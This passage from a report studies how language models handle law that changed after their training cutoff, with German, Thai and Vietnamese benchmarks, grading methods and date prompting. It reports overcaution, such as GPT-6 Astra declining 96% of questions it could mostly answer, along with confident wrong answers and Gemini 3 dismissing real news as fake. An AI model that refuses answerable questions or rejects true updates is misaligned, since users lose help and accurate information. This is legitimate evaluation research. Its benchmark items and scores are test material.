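A model that has a poor idea of its cutoff could still be safe to use if it declined questions about later events. Models vary widely in how often they do this. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after its last drop, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and the smallest Gemma 3 model declined 13%.

Some current models decline to answer far more often than they need to. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the questions for January to September 2026, with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. It gave that answer 96% of the time and answered nearly all the rest correctly. When it had to choose an option, it was right on 54% of the same questions, about twice the rate of guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra declined less often (64%), but only about half of its answers were correct.

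These tests probably overestimate how often a model will decline to state an outdated rule. Their questions concern particular recent events, and most include a date, which signals that the answer may lie beyond the model's knowledge. A tenant who asks whether an objection can go by email gives no such signal. (Prior and colleagues also looked at refusals, on amended German statutes, which the next section covers.)

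Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a factory worker's blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre called for action. The model relied on higher American thresholds and did not mention that the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The example is partly about jurisdiction, since an EU limit does not replace an American one, but nothing in the answer suggested that its information might be out of date.

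### A procedure for one body of law

None of these studies measured a cutoff for a body of law, such as German tenancy law or a country's employment statutes, but their methods adapt well to that task. The sample sizes and thresholds below are suggestions.

1. **List dated amendments.** Use the official gazette, and cover at least two years before the stated cutoff and several months after it. Record the old text, the new text, the publication date and the commencement date. Leave out spelling corrections and any change that a model could guess. Take the amendments from several acts, because a model that has missed one act will probably get every question about it wrong.
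2. **Write a question for each amendment.** Describe events that clearly fall under the new version, and ask for the result. For section 574b, the question could be whether an objection that a tenant emailed on 20 February 2025 is valid. Use the language of the statute.
3. **Ask without search or documents.** Otherwise use the same model version and settings as in the real product. Jia found that another of the study's measurements changed when the same model ran at a different numerical precision. Ask each question several times, first allowing the model to decline and then requiring an answer, since GPT-6 Astra's results show that a refusal doesn't prove ignorance.
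4. **Sort the answers by publication date.** Count how many apply the new rule, apply the old one or make some other mistake. Few bodies of law change often enough for monthly figures, so group the amendments by quarter or half-year.
5. **Record the last date reliably known.** Choose a pass mark beforehand, such as 90%, and record the end of the last period before the score first falls below it. A correct answer about a later, much-discussed reform does not move the date.
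6. **Treat every later change as unknown.** Before anyone relies on a provision, check whether it has changed since the recorded date. If it has, give the model the current text.

Suppose a model with a stated cutoff of January 2025 applies 19 of 20 amendments published in the first half of 2024, 13 of 20 from the second half, and 2 of 20 from the first half of 2025. The date to record is 30 June 2024. Even 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is compatible with a true success rate from about 76% to 99%.

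A model can also answer correctly because its training data included the bill. The draft that changed section 574b was public seven months before the act appeared in the gazette, so a model might give the new wording even if its training data doesn't show that parliament adopted it. If many correct answers concern changes with long public debates, the recorded cutoff date may be too late.

The date does not change unless the weights do, so the operator needs to run the test only once for each body of law. But somebody has to keep the list of later changes up to date. The operator should repeat the test after switching models, or if the company may have updated the model without changing its name.

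### How early to set the date

The main argument for a conservative date is that one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. If the operator treats a known amendment as unknown, the software looks up a text that the model could have recited. But treating an unknown amendment as known may lead a tenant to give up a valid claim, and nothing in the answer will reveal the error. The gradual declines that Li and colleagues measured also support a conservative date.

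An early date also has drawbacks. Each month earlier adds provisions to look up, which makes answers slower and more expensive, and retrieval introduces errors too. If the operator prints a warning on every answer that might be affected, users will probably stop reading the warnings. Separate dates for separate subjects would reduce both problems, but each date needs its own set of test questions. For a law that hardly ever changes, a very early date has almost no drawbacks.

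Choosing a conservative date does not catch older changes that the model never properly learned. In the example above, the model got one amendment wrong even in its best period. Models are most likely to be wrong about provisions that stood unchanged for decades before being amended, and the important ones are worth checking individually, whatever the date of the amendment.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned after the chosen date does not replace looking up the law. Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as of a past date. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, so the later knowledge was still affecting its answers.

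For newer-law errors, where the risk is that the model has learned too much, the useful date is the latest one from which the model could have any information. Paleka and colleagues point out that this is the release date, unless somebody has since added newer information to the system prompt. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of 30 April 2026 and a release date of 3 September, so an operator should assume that it may apply either the old or the new version of a rule that changed between those dates.

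## Testing a model on law that changed after its cutoff

An operator who knows roughly where a model's knowledge of the law ends still needs to find out how much of the law has changed since then and how the model answers questions about the changes. The largest count of such changes comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared the sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the text current on 1 September 2026, and found that 50.7% of the decisions cite at least one section that lawmakers have since amended or repealed.

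This doesn't mean half of Thai law changes during the life of a model, because the decisions span decades and a decision counts if even one section it cites has changed. The Supreme Court decisions go back to 1935, and 67% of them cite changed law, against 23% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. Among the 1,670 cases the researchers chose for their benchmark, 71% cite changed law, although 65% of the individual citations are still current.

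The team's earlier benchmark, NitiBench, gives a better idea of how much the law changes over a model's lifetime. Its main part has 3,729 questions on the Civil and Commercial Code, with answers based on the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in those answers are out of date, including one to the section on the age for marriage, which the marriage equality act amended in 2025. The rate probably varies a lot between fields. At some point, lawmakers had amended 25% of the cited sections of the Code, compared with 72% of the sections cited in a small set of tax questions.

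Few legal benchmarks would reveal that an answer relies on outdated law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only ten give the date of every item and nine record which version of a statute the correct answer relies on. Prior and colleagues do score the version a model applied in their German benchmark, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that none does. But widely used benchmarks such as LegalBench don't record versions, so a high score on them is no evidence that a model's answers reflect current law.

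### What the wrong version costs

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also measured how much worse a model's answers get when it is given the wrong version of a law. They gave 13 open-weight models the facts of a case, its date and the sections that the court had relied on. One run used the wording in force on the day of the decision, and another used the current wording. Three other models marked each answer from 0 to 10 on the scale used for the Thai bar exam, where an answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4.

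| What happened to the cited law | Cases | Average loss from reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| – only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| – the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

In one of the cases, an insured woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the act did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that reads the current text awards the sister the money.

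The size of an amendment is a poor guide to its effect. Size here means the distance between the old and new texts, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the texts' sets of overlapping three-character sequences. The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common. Changes of wording barely lowered the model's score at any distance, while rule changes lowered it by 0.21 points even when the edit was small and by 0.54 when it was large. For example, a section of the Bankruptcy Act that protects good-faith buyers used to refer to the two sections before it. An amendment limited the reference to one of them, and a buyer in one of the test cases would have lost the protection. Software that compares texts can therefore find amendments, but someone still has to read them to see which ones matter.

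The loss of 0.45 points out of 10 looks small partly because it is an average, which hides the few cases, like the sister's, in which the outcome depends entirely on the version of the law. Most of the loss on amended law comes from the reasoning, since the models reached the court's verdict almost as often with the current text (57.6%) as with the right one (59.2%). Counting correct verdicts would therefore miss most of the loss. Checking section numbers would miss it too, because the models cited nearly the same sections with either text.

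The figure for repealed law has a different cause. A repealed section has no current text for the models to read, so 0.79 measures the effect of leaving the section out. The better models generally lost more, probably because they rely more on the text they receive. Muse Glimmer, which scored highest of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law.

All these losses come from newer-law errors, in which the models applied current law to older cases. Applying outdated law to a current case may well cause similar losses, but the researchers did not measure that. They also gave the models the text of the law instead of relying on the models' memory.

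A separate ranking of 33 models in November 2026 did test memory of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force, and it invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited from memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model with downloadable weights, went from 3.79 to 6.39 with search. The strongest models clearly know a lot of Thai law, but the ranking uses decided cases, some from as early as 1949, so a high score doesn't show that a model has learned the latest amendments.

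### Building a test

A test for stale answers can start from the same kind of dated amendments used to find a model's effective cutoff. The steps below follow the method Prior and colleagues used for German statutes, but add fuller records in the fourth step, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend.

1. Find provisions whose new version took effect after the model's training cutoff, and put each new version next to the one it replaced.
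2. Keep only substantive changes, such as a change to a right, a duty, a deadline, an amount or the authority responsible.
3. Write a short case, with a date, that the new version governs and in which the old version would give a different result.
4. Write the correct answer, and record the governing date, both versions and the result under each.
5. Have lawyers check that the answer is right and that the result really depends on the version.

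This process produced the question about the tenant's email. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its laws, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website that publishes unofficial ones. They had a program pick provisions at random from six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act, rather than use standard textbook cases, which models have probably seen many times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then classified each change as substantive or not and wrote the case and the answer.

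Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 generated questions and accepted 312, less than half. Some of the rejected questions depended on an editorial change, which Gemini had been instructed to exclude. In others, both versions of the law led to the same result, the answer contained a legal error, or the question combined several issues.

Of the accepted questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, 113 concern older law, and 84 concern older law and require several provisions at once. The team kept 39 questions that belong to pairs about the same amendment, to see whether models answer consistently. A model that has missed an amendment will probably get both questions wrong, so the set provides somewhat less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

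Testers can use real judgments instead of invented cases. Huang and colleagues used 51,956 Chinese judgments and treated the provisions each court cited as the correct answer. Judgments supply realistic facts and an authoritative result. But disputes can take years to decide, so a team testing a model on a six-month-old amendment will find few judgments that apply it.

Another option is to invent the amendment. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test on the enforcement of environmental law, starts from real cases and uses GPT-5.5 to alter the provision that applied, for example by changing the range of the fine. The tested model receives the same facts once with the original provision and once with the altered one. No model can have memorised an invented amendment, so the test doesn't go out of date. But it only measures whether a model follows a provision it is given. A company whose product answers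 from memory needs to test it on real amendments. *LawShift*, a benchmark for systems that predict judgments, divides statutory changes into 31 types, and a similar list could help a team cover more than fines and deadlines.

Test builders should keep at least some questions private. Published questions can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more up to date than it is. Prior and colleagues have published their question set. Akarajaradwong and colleagues released 498 cases but keep another 500 secret. If a model does much better on the public cases than on the secret ones, they assume it has seen the public ones.

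### Results on German statutes

Prior and colleagues put the 115 questions on recent amendments to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended before November 2024. Each model answered in four settings:

- from memory;
- with web search, where the model decides whether to search and what to search for;
- with retrieval by similarity, where software reads the date in the question, discards every version that was not valid then, and supplies the provisions whose text is closest in meaning to the question;
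- with retrieval by table of contents, which uses the same date filter but lets the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

In both retrieval settings, the model first had to name the statute that applied. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its outcome, reasoning, cited provisions and the version of the law it applied. The table shows the percentage of answers with full marks.

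| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Provisions | Version | Refusals (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, from memory | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by similarity | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by contents | 83% | 46% | 48% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, from memory | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
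| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by similarity | 87% | 51% | 50% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by contents | 83% | 50% | 48% | 71% | 2 |

Even with retrieval, only about half of the answers met the strict standard of full marks for reasoning, although the average scores in those settings ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 for reasoning and version, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged about 0.1. A few correct versions from memory are to be expected, because some of the amendments were public before they took effect.

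Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 far more than it helped ChatGPT-5.1, which applied the right version of the law only slightly more often with search than without it. One possible reason is that a model may not search for a rule it can already recite. Another is that a search can return old pages about the previous rule.

The two retrieval methods did about equally well, but accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions. The filter therefore seems to matter more than how the software picks provisions. The design favours the filter, though, because the questions contain a date that simple software can read, and real users often leave the date out.

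Both models are old, and newer ones have presumably learned the January 2025 amendments. But newer models are still likely to score low when answering from memory about amendments published after their own training data ends. Scores with retrieval should rise as models get better at reading and reasoning.

Prior and colleagues tested three newer models on the questions about older law, where the current version of the law gives the wrong result and the model has to apply an earlier one. The table shows the percentage of fully correct outcomes, with a range where the two retrieval methods differed.

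| Model | Questions | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One provision | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several provisions | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One provision | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several provisions | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One provision | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several provisions | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

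Retrieval helped all three models, but even with the date filter, DeepSeek V3.2 failed to reach a fully correct outcome on about 50% to 61% of the questions. Some of ChatGPT-5.2's failures were refusals. With retrieval by similarity, it declined to answer 20 of the 84 questions that needed several provisions and reached the correct outcome on 48 of the other 64.

With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on the scale from 0 to 1) on cases dated after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent content and so return the current version of the law, which is more likely to mislead a model about an old case. They report mixed evidence on whether models are themselves biased towards newer law.

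### Right outcomes for the wrong reasons

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 46 of the 115 recent questions. It got full marks for the version of the law on only 16 and for its reasoning on none, so at least 30 of its correct outcomes came without a fully correct version. Prior and colleagues attribute this to the many yes-or-no questions, which a random guess would get right half the time.

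Both models scored below 50%, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. A model that confidently applies the old rule will always get a well-made question wrong, so a low score suggests stale knowledge more than ignorance. An operator who saw only the 40% score might conclude that the model had learned 40% of the amendments, when the true share was much smaller.

The form of the question can greatly change a model's score. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the dates of Chinese statutes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was right 54% of the time when it had to say whether a given version was in force on a given date, but only 13% of the time when it had to name the version in force. Stronger models also did poorly on the open question. The best score was about 61%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 93% on the yes-or-no question.

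Asking for an amount or a deadline makes guessing much harder. In one of the German cases, an auditor negligently approved faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company lost €1.2 million. The statute limited the auditor's liability to €1 million at the time, and the limit for such companies is now €1.5 million. If the question asked how much the company can recover, instead of whether it can recover the full amount, an answer of €1 million would indicate that the model applied the old limit, and €1.2 million that it applied the new one.

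For yes-or-no questions, a team can write two versions with the same facts, one dated before the change and one after, and give credit only if the model gets both right. This lowers the chance of earning credit by random guessing from one half to one quarter. Comparing the two answers also shows which error the model makes. A model that knows only the old rule gets only the earlier case right, while one that always applies the new rule gets only the later case right.

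A test should count refusals separately from wrong answers and use the product's real prompt, because the prompt can affect how often a model refuses. Prior and colleagues write that the models rarely signalled uncertainty, and ChatGPT-5.1 answered all 115 questions from memory. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of them, or 19%. The prompt had told both models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, though in this setting there were none, and had given them a fixed sentence to use when the information was insufficient. Claude may therefore have declined some questions only because it was following these instructions.

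A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answer is correct. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer products on 60 cases in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of the cases, the search tool Perplexity in 15% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. Ten of the cases concerned a 2018 reform that made it easier for a party to force the other side to perform a contract. Accuracy on these was 70% for ChatGPT, 60% for Perplexity and 50% for Meta AI, well below the products' results on basic contract law.

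The reform came years before the models' training data ended, so the training cutoff doesn't explain these errors. John and colleagues suggest that decades of older judgments outweighed the reform, though they could not inspect the products to confirm this. With ten cases, the gap between 70% and 50% is two answers. The prompt told each product to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the confidence scores.

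### Grading the answers

Checking hundreds of written answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have another model compare each one with the correct answer. This is risky when the law has changed, because a grading model that also learned the old rule may accept an outdated answer or reject a correct one.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely 13 grading models follow the answer key. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the models to grade by the reference given. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The usual error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on each of the four question sets.

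An amendment is more like a plausible replacement than a random one, and plausible replacements lowered GPT-4o's score less, by 8 to 22 points. The effect was also weaker for facts that change often, but for a model trained before the amendment, a rule that had stood for decades resembles a fact that never changes. Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its errors but did not eliminate them, and asking it to reason step by step sometimes made them worse.

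Prior and colleagues checked their grader against a legal expert, who scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.75 overall and 0.82 on the questions about recent amendments, so the grader probably did not rely much on the same outdated law as the models. Agreement was lower for answers from memory and web search (0.59 to 0.64) than for answers with retrieval. The low scores for answers from memory are therefore somewhat less exact, but the gap is far too large for grading errors to explain.

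A grader that works for short answers may fail on longer ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a full judgment. The grading model's marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, use exact matching to grade answers on French tax law. They check for the right article number and figure because they expect a grading model to inherit the bias it is supposed to measure. With exact matching, an answer of 25% is marked wrong if the rate at the time was 33⅓%, regardless of which rate a grading model has learned. But exact matching can't assess reasoning, and many amendments don't involve a number.

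A mixture of grading methods is probably best for most operators. Software can check amounts, dates and fixed legal terms. A grading model can handle the rest if it receives the old and new versions of the provision and has to state which one the answer applied. A lawyer should then review a sample, including every answer that reached the correct outcome but applied the wrong version.

### An estimate for 10,000 questions

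To estimate the number of errors from a test score, an operator also needs to know how many questions depend on changed law. If users ask N questions, a share s of them depends on changed law, and the model applies the correct version to a share v of those, the expected number of answers based on the wrong version is N × s × (1 − v).

Suppose that users ask 10,000 questions and that 2.3% of them, or 230, depend on law that has changed. ChatGPT-5.1 applied a fully correct version of the law from memory 13.9% of the time, so about 198 answers would be wrong. With retrieval by similarity, it did so 74.8% of the time, so about 58 would be wrong.

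This estimate combines the rate of change in Thai law with error rates on German law, so it isn't a forecast for either country. The 2.3% is a share of citations in a benchmark, and real questions may differ. Some of the Thai amendments may have changed only the wording, which would make the true number lower, but people are more likely to ask about a rule that has just changed, which would raise it. The German rates are also uncertain, since 13.9% is 16 answers out of 115 and is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 21%.

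The calculation also leaves out the other 9,770 questions, which are about unchanged law. Retrieval prevents 140 errors in this example, but if it raised the error rate on those questions by about 1.4 percentage points, it would add as many errors as it prevents. A test should therefore include questions about unchanged law.

The errors would affect only users who asked about one of the changed provisions, and nearly all of those users would get a wrong answer. An operator with a list of the changed provisions can concentrate on them.

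### When to test again

Repeating old questions tells the operator little about a product that answers from memory while its weights stay the same, but the test needs new questions as the law changes. If the product uses web search, its results can change from one day to the next, so the operator should repeat the whole test regularly.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The operator switches models, or the developer updates the current one | Run all the questions |
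| Someone changes the system prompt, the search tool or the document collection | Run all the questions in the finished product |
| The official gazette publishes an amendment | Write a pair of questions, dated before and after it takes effect, and run both |
| A court overturns or reinterprets a provision | Correct the reference answers, then run the affected questions |
| The team changes the grading model | Compare its marks with a lawyer's on a sample |

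The operator should test the model when an amendment is published, so that there is time to correct the product before the new rule applies. The operator should repeat the test on the day the amendment takes effect, when users start to need the new answer and any instruction or filter based on the current date will start to select it.

Reference answers can also go out of date. NitiBench's questions had no case dates, so an amendment could make a correct answer wrong without anyone noticing. An answer about events on a stated date lasts longer because later amendments don't normally affect it, but a retroactive law or a new judgment can still change it. In 2022 the Indian Supreme Court held that the 2018 reform did not apply to earlier contracts, and in late 2024 it recalled that judgment. Anyone testing models on this point would have had to revise the reference answer, although the statute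 had not changed.

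## Telling the model the date and what has changed

The easiest remedy for stale answers is a few lines in the system prompt, which an operator can write in minutes and revise whenever the law changes. These lines can give today's date, warn the model that what it learned in training may be outdated, or supply the new rule. Anthropic does all three in the prompt for its Claude app. The November version, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), includes the date and time of the conversation, which software fills in. It gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and instructs the model to point users to web search when newer events may have made its knowledge outdated. It also describes events of June 2026, which the model could not have learned in training.

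Telling the model the date helps only if it has already learned the new rule. A model that has learned only the old section 574b can't deduce from "20 February 2025" that a tenant may now object by email. The German test cases of Prior and colleagues all contained dates, and models answering from memory still rarely applied the right version of the law.

Telling the model to doubt its knowledge can at best make it warn that its answer may be outdated. The tenant would learn that the rule may have changed, but not whether the email counts. If the model doesn't know about the amendment, it can answer correctly only if it is given the new rule.

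### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

A model that gives the right date when asked may not use that date in the rest of its answer. A Stanford team, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this with two measures:

- **The stated year.** The researchers gave the model ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year, and averaged the years it gave.
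- **The implied year.** They had the model continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb (*was*, *were*) with that of a present or future one (*is*, *are*, *will*). The implied year is the first year for which the past tense is less likely.

In 13 models without conversational training, the year implied by verb tenses differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.7 years, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they designed it to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, not the end of its training data. Verb tenses don't show how recent a model's legal knowledge is, because a model can use the right tense for 2023 and know none of that year's amendments.

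The team then added "The current year is [year]" to the system prompt of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year it implied matched in only 1.7%. Neither fine-tuning on text with shifted years nor editing the weights directly reliably changed both the stated and the implied year.

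The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for an operator, who usually needs to move the model forward by one to three years. It corresponds to six of the 351 years, and most of the others were decades away from the training data. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the implied year was also 2029, but when it gave 2041, the implied year was 2024. Larger models did not consistently do better, although the implied year matched the prompt 53% of the time for Qwen3.5-27B and only 1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models stated the right year every time.

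Van Adrichem and colleagues' results show that asking a model for the date is a poor way to check whether a date in the system prompt works. They asked no legal questions, so the results don't show that a model will apply old law. Tense could directly affect answers about changes that lawmakers announce in advance. Training data from autumn 2024 may contain statements that section 574b "will" change in January, and a model could repeat the future tense in February, when the new rule already applies.

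### Knowing the new rule and answering with the old one

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a benchmark built on this reform, shows what models do with a legal change that they have learned. Official tables determine the correct answer to each of its 7,995 questions, which fall into seven types. The few places that the reform did not change serve as a control.

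| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | How many provinces does Vietnam have now? | 12 |
| Old province | Which province now covers the area of Bình Dương? | 378 |
| Composition | Which former provinces make up Ho Chi Minh City? | 34 |
| Membership | Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune in? | 3,501 |
| Existence | Is Bình Dương province an administrative unit today? | 308 |
| Address | How does this old address read under the new structure? | 1,200 |
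| Successor | Which new ward or commune covers the area of Lạc An? | 2,562 |

Twelve models answered questions from this full set. For the main experiment, Phan and Nguyen gave 67 models short questions in three forms: plain, with "as of" and a recent month at the start, and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation. They focused on wards whose old province had merged into one with a different name. A model counted as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganisation, it gave only the new province for at least half of these wards. At least 20 of the 67 models passed.

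Fourteen of those 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions. Many of their answers gave only the old province, with no sign that anything had changed. Six of the 20 models were right every time when the question included the date, and eight were right every time when it named the reform. The date helped some models much less. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was right 20% of the time with the date and 78% of the time with the reform named.

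A later training cutoff does not guarantee up-to-date answers. Nine Claude models had learned about the reform, but they often still gave the old province in answer to plain questions. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province for about half of these questions, and the other seven models did so for at most a tenth.

The wording of a test can also give a misleading picture of a model. When questions don't mention a legal reform, the model can seem to have no information about it even if it does. Naming the reform in the questions makes the model look more reliable than it will be for ordinary users, who rarely mention the amending act.

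An old address in a question may prompt a model to answer from the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by leaving out the old province, but 19 of the 20 models still named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. They then asked about wards by their new names, without the abolished district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in at least 85% of these cases, so the old address had been prompting their outdated answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

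Legal questions may have the same problem. A tenant who asks whether an objection needs "written form" is using a term from the old section 574b, which could make the model more likely to answer with the old rule.

Naming a reform can also cause errors. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign wards to a different province when their province had not changed, and accuracy on these wards fell by about 20 percentage points with either hint. On one group of questions about unchanged places, naming the reform lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 33%. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the knowledge test, improved from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reorganisation, but probably by guessing a neighbouring province. A prompt stating only that tenancy law "has changed recently" might lead a model to invent changes, so the operator should also test the model on rules that stayed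 the same.

Models often got the outline of the reform right but not the details. GPT-6 correctly named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that were merged into others, but it gave the right new ward only 40% of the time, even when the prompt named the reform. Similarly, a model may correctly report that a statute was amended but be unable to give the new deadline, and adding the current date to the prompt doesn't supply it.

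### Where to put the date

Phan and Nguyen also compared putting the date in the system prompt with putting it in the question. They planned this comparison only after seeing their first results, and ran it once on 80 wards without naming the province in the question. Some models ran with *reasoning*, which means they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Where the model gets the date | Reasoning | Answers giving only the old province |
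|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Off or on | 78–100% |
| System prompt, "today is" | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| System prompt, "today is" | On | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi K3, 29–49% for two others |
| Question, "as of" | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Question, "as of" | On | 0% for seven of eight models |
| Earlier message or tool result | Off | 69–99% |

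Replacing today's date in the system prompt with an "as of" phrase in the question cut the share of old answers from GPT-6 without reasoning by 74 percentage points. Both wording and position contributed. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt to the question helped six of eight models, but putting an "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may read a date in the system prompt as the current date and one in the question as a limit on what the user is asking about.

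Giving the models a tool that looks up the date was not enough. Without an instruction to use it, five of the six models never used it. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and still gave the old province every time.

A model that no longer gives only the old answer may still not give the new one clearly. With reasoning enabled and the date in the system prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96% of its answers, almost always the old one first. A reader would notice the change, but software that copies the first name into an address field would usually enter the old province.

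An operator can have software add "As of 5 December 2026" to the start of every question. This should cost little, even though providers often save money by *caching*, which means reusing the computation for a prompt whose beginning has not changed. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic puts the date near the end of its prompt, which suits caching. The user's question comes after that, so adding a date to it leaves the earlier text unchanged. But today's date is wrong for a dispute about past events, and adding it to such a question would make the model more likely to apply a newer law by mistake.

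Before adding a date, the operator should check whether the model already receives one. Some models come with a *chat template*, a fixed frame for the conversation, that inserts the date automatically. Muse Glimmer's template does this. The model named only the new province for 55% of the plain questions with the template's date and for 9% without it. An outside provider may also add a date. GPT-5.5, accessed through a reseller, gave the correct date every time it was asked but still answered every plain question with the old province.

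A date in the system prompt can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which changing only the date moved scores on such questions by up to 14 percentage points.

All the Vietnamese results concern one reform and use questions that software generated from templates. Repeating some runs changed the totals by up to 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. The advantage of putting "as of" in the question is mostly too large for this variation to explain, but the percentages may differ for tenancy or tax law.

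### When the model rejects the date

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes an extreme case from November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not get it to treat the year as 2025. The model's training data went only to 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. When he gave it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, the model labelled them fake. With search on, it checked the headlines and used the correct date.

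Another user's post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes milder behaviour during ordinary editing work. In its summarised reasoning, the model treated a newsletter about recent events as fiction because the events took place in 2025. These are anecdotes about one model that is now a year old, but they suggest testing whether a model treats an update as true, as well as whether the update is correct.

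### What developers' notices have contained

An *update notice* is a passage in the system prompt that tells the model about a particular change. Anthropic publishes prompts for its apps, so outsiders can see how its notices have developed.

The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), includes a notice that Donald Trump won the November 2024 US election and took office in January 2025. The same prompt gives May 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff, so the model should have known this already. Anthropic may have kept the notice from an older model's prompt, or may have added it deliberately because models know less about the last months of their training data. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 does not include the notice.

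Another passage, on eating disorders, has a single sentence that directs users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because the previous referral, NEDA's helpline, has closed permanently.

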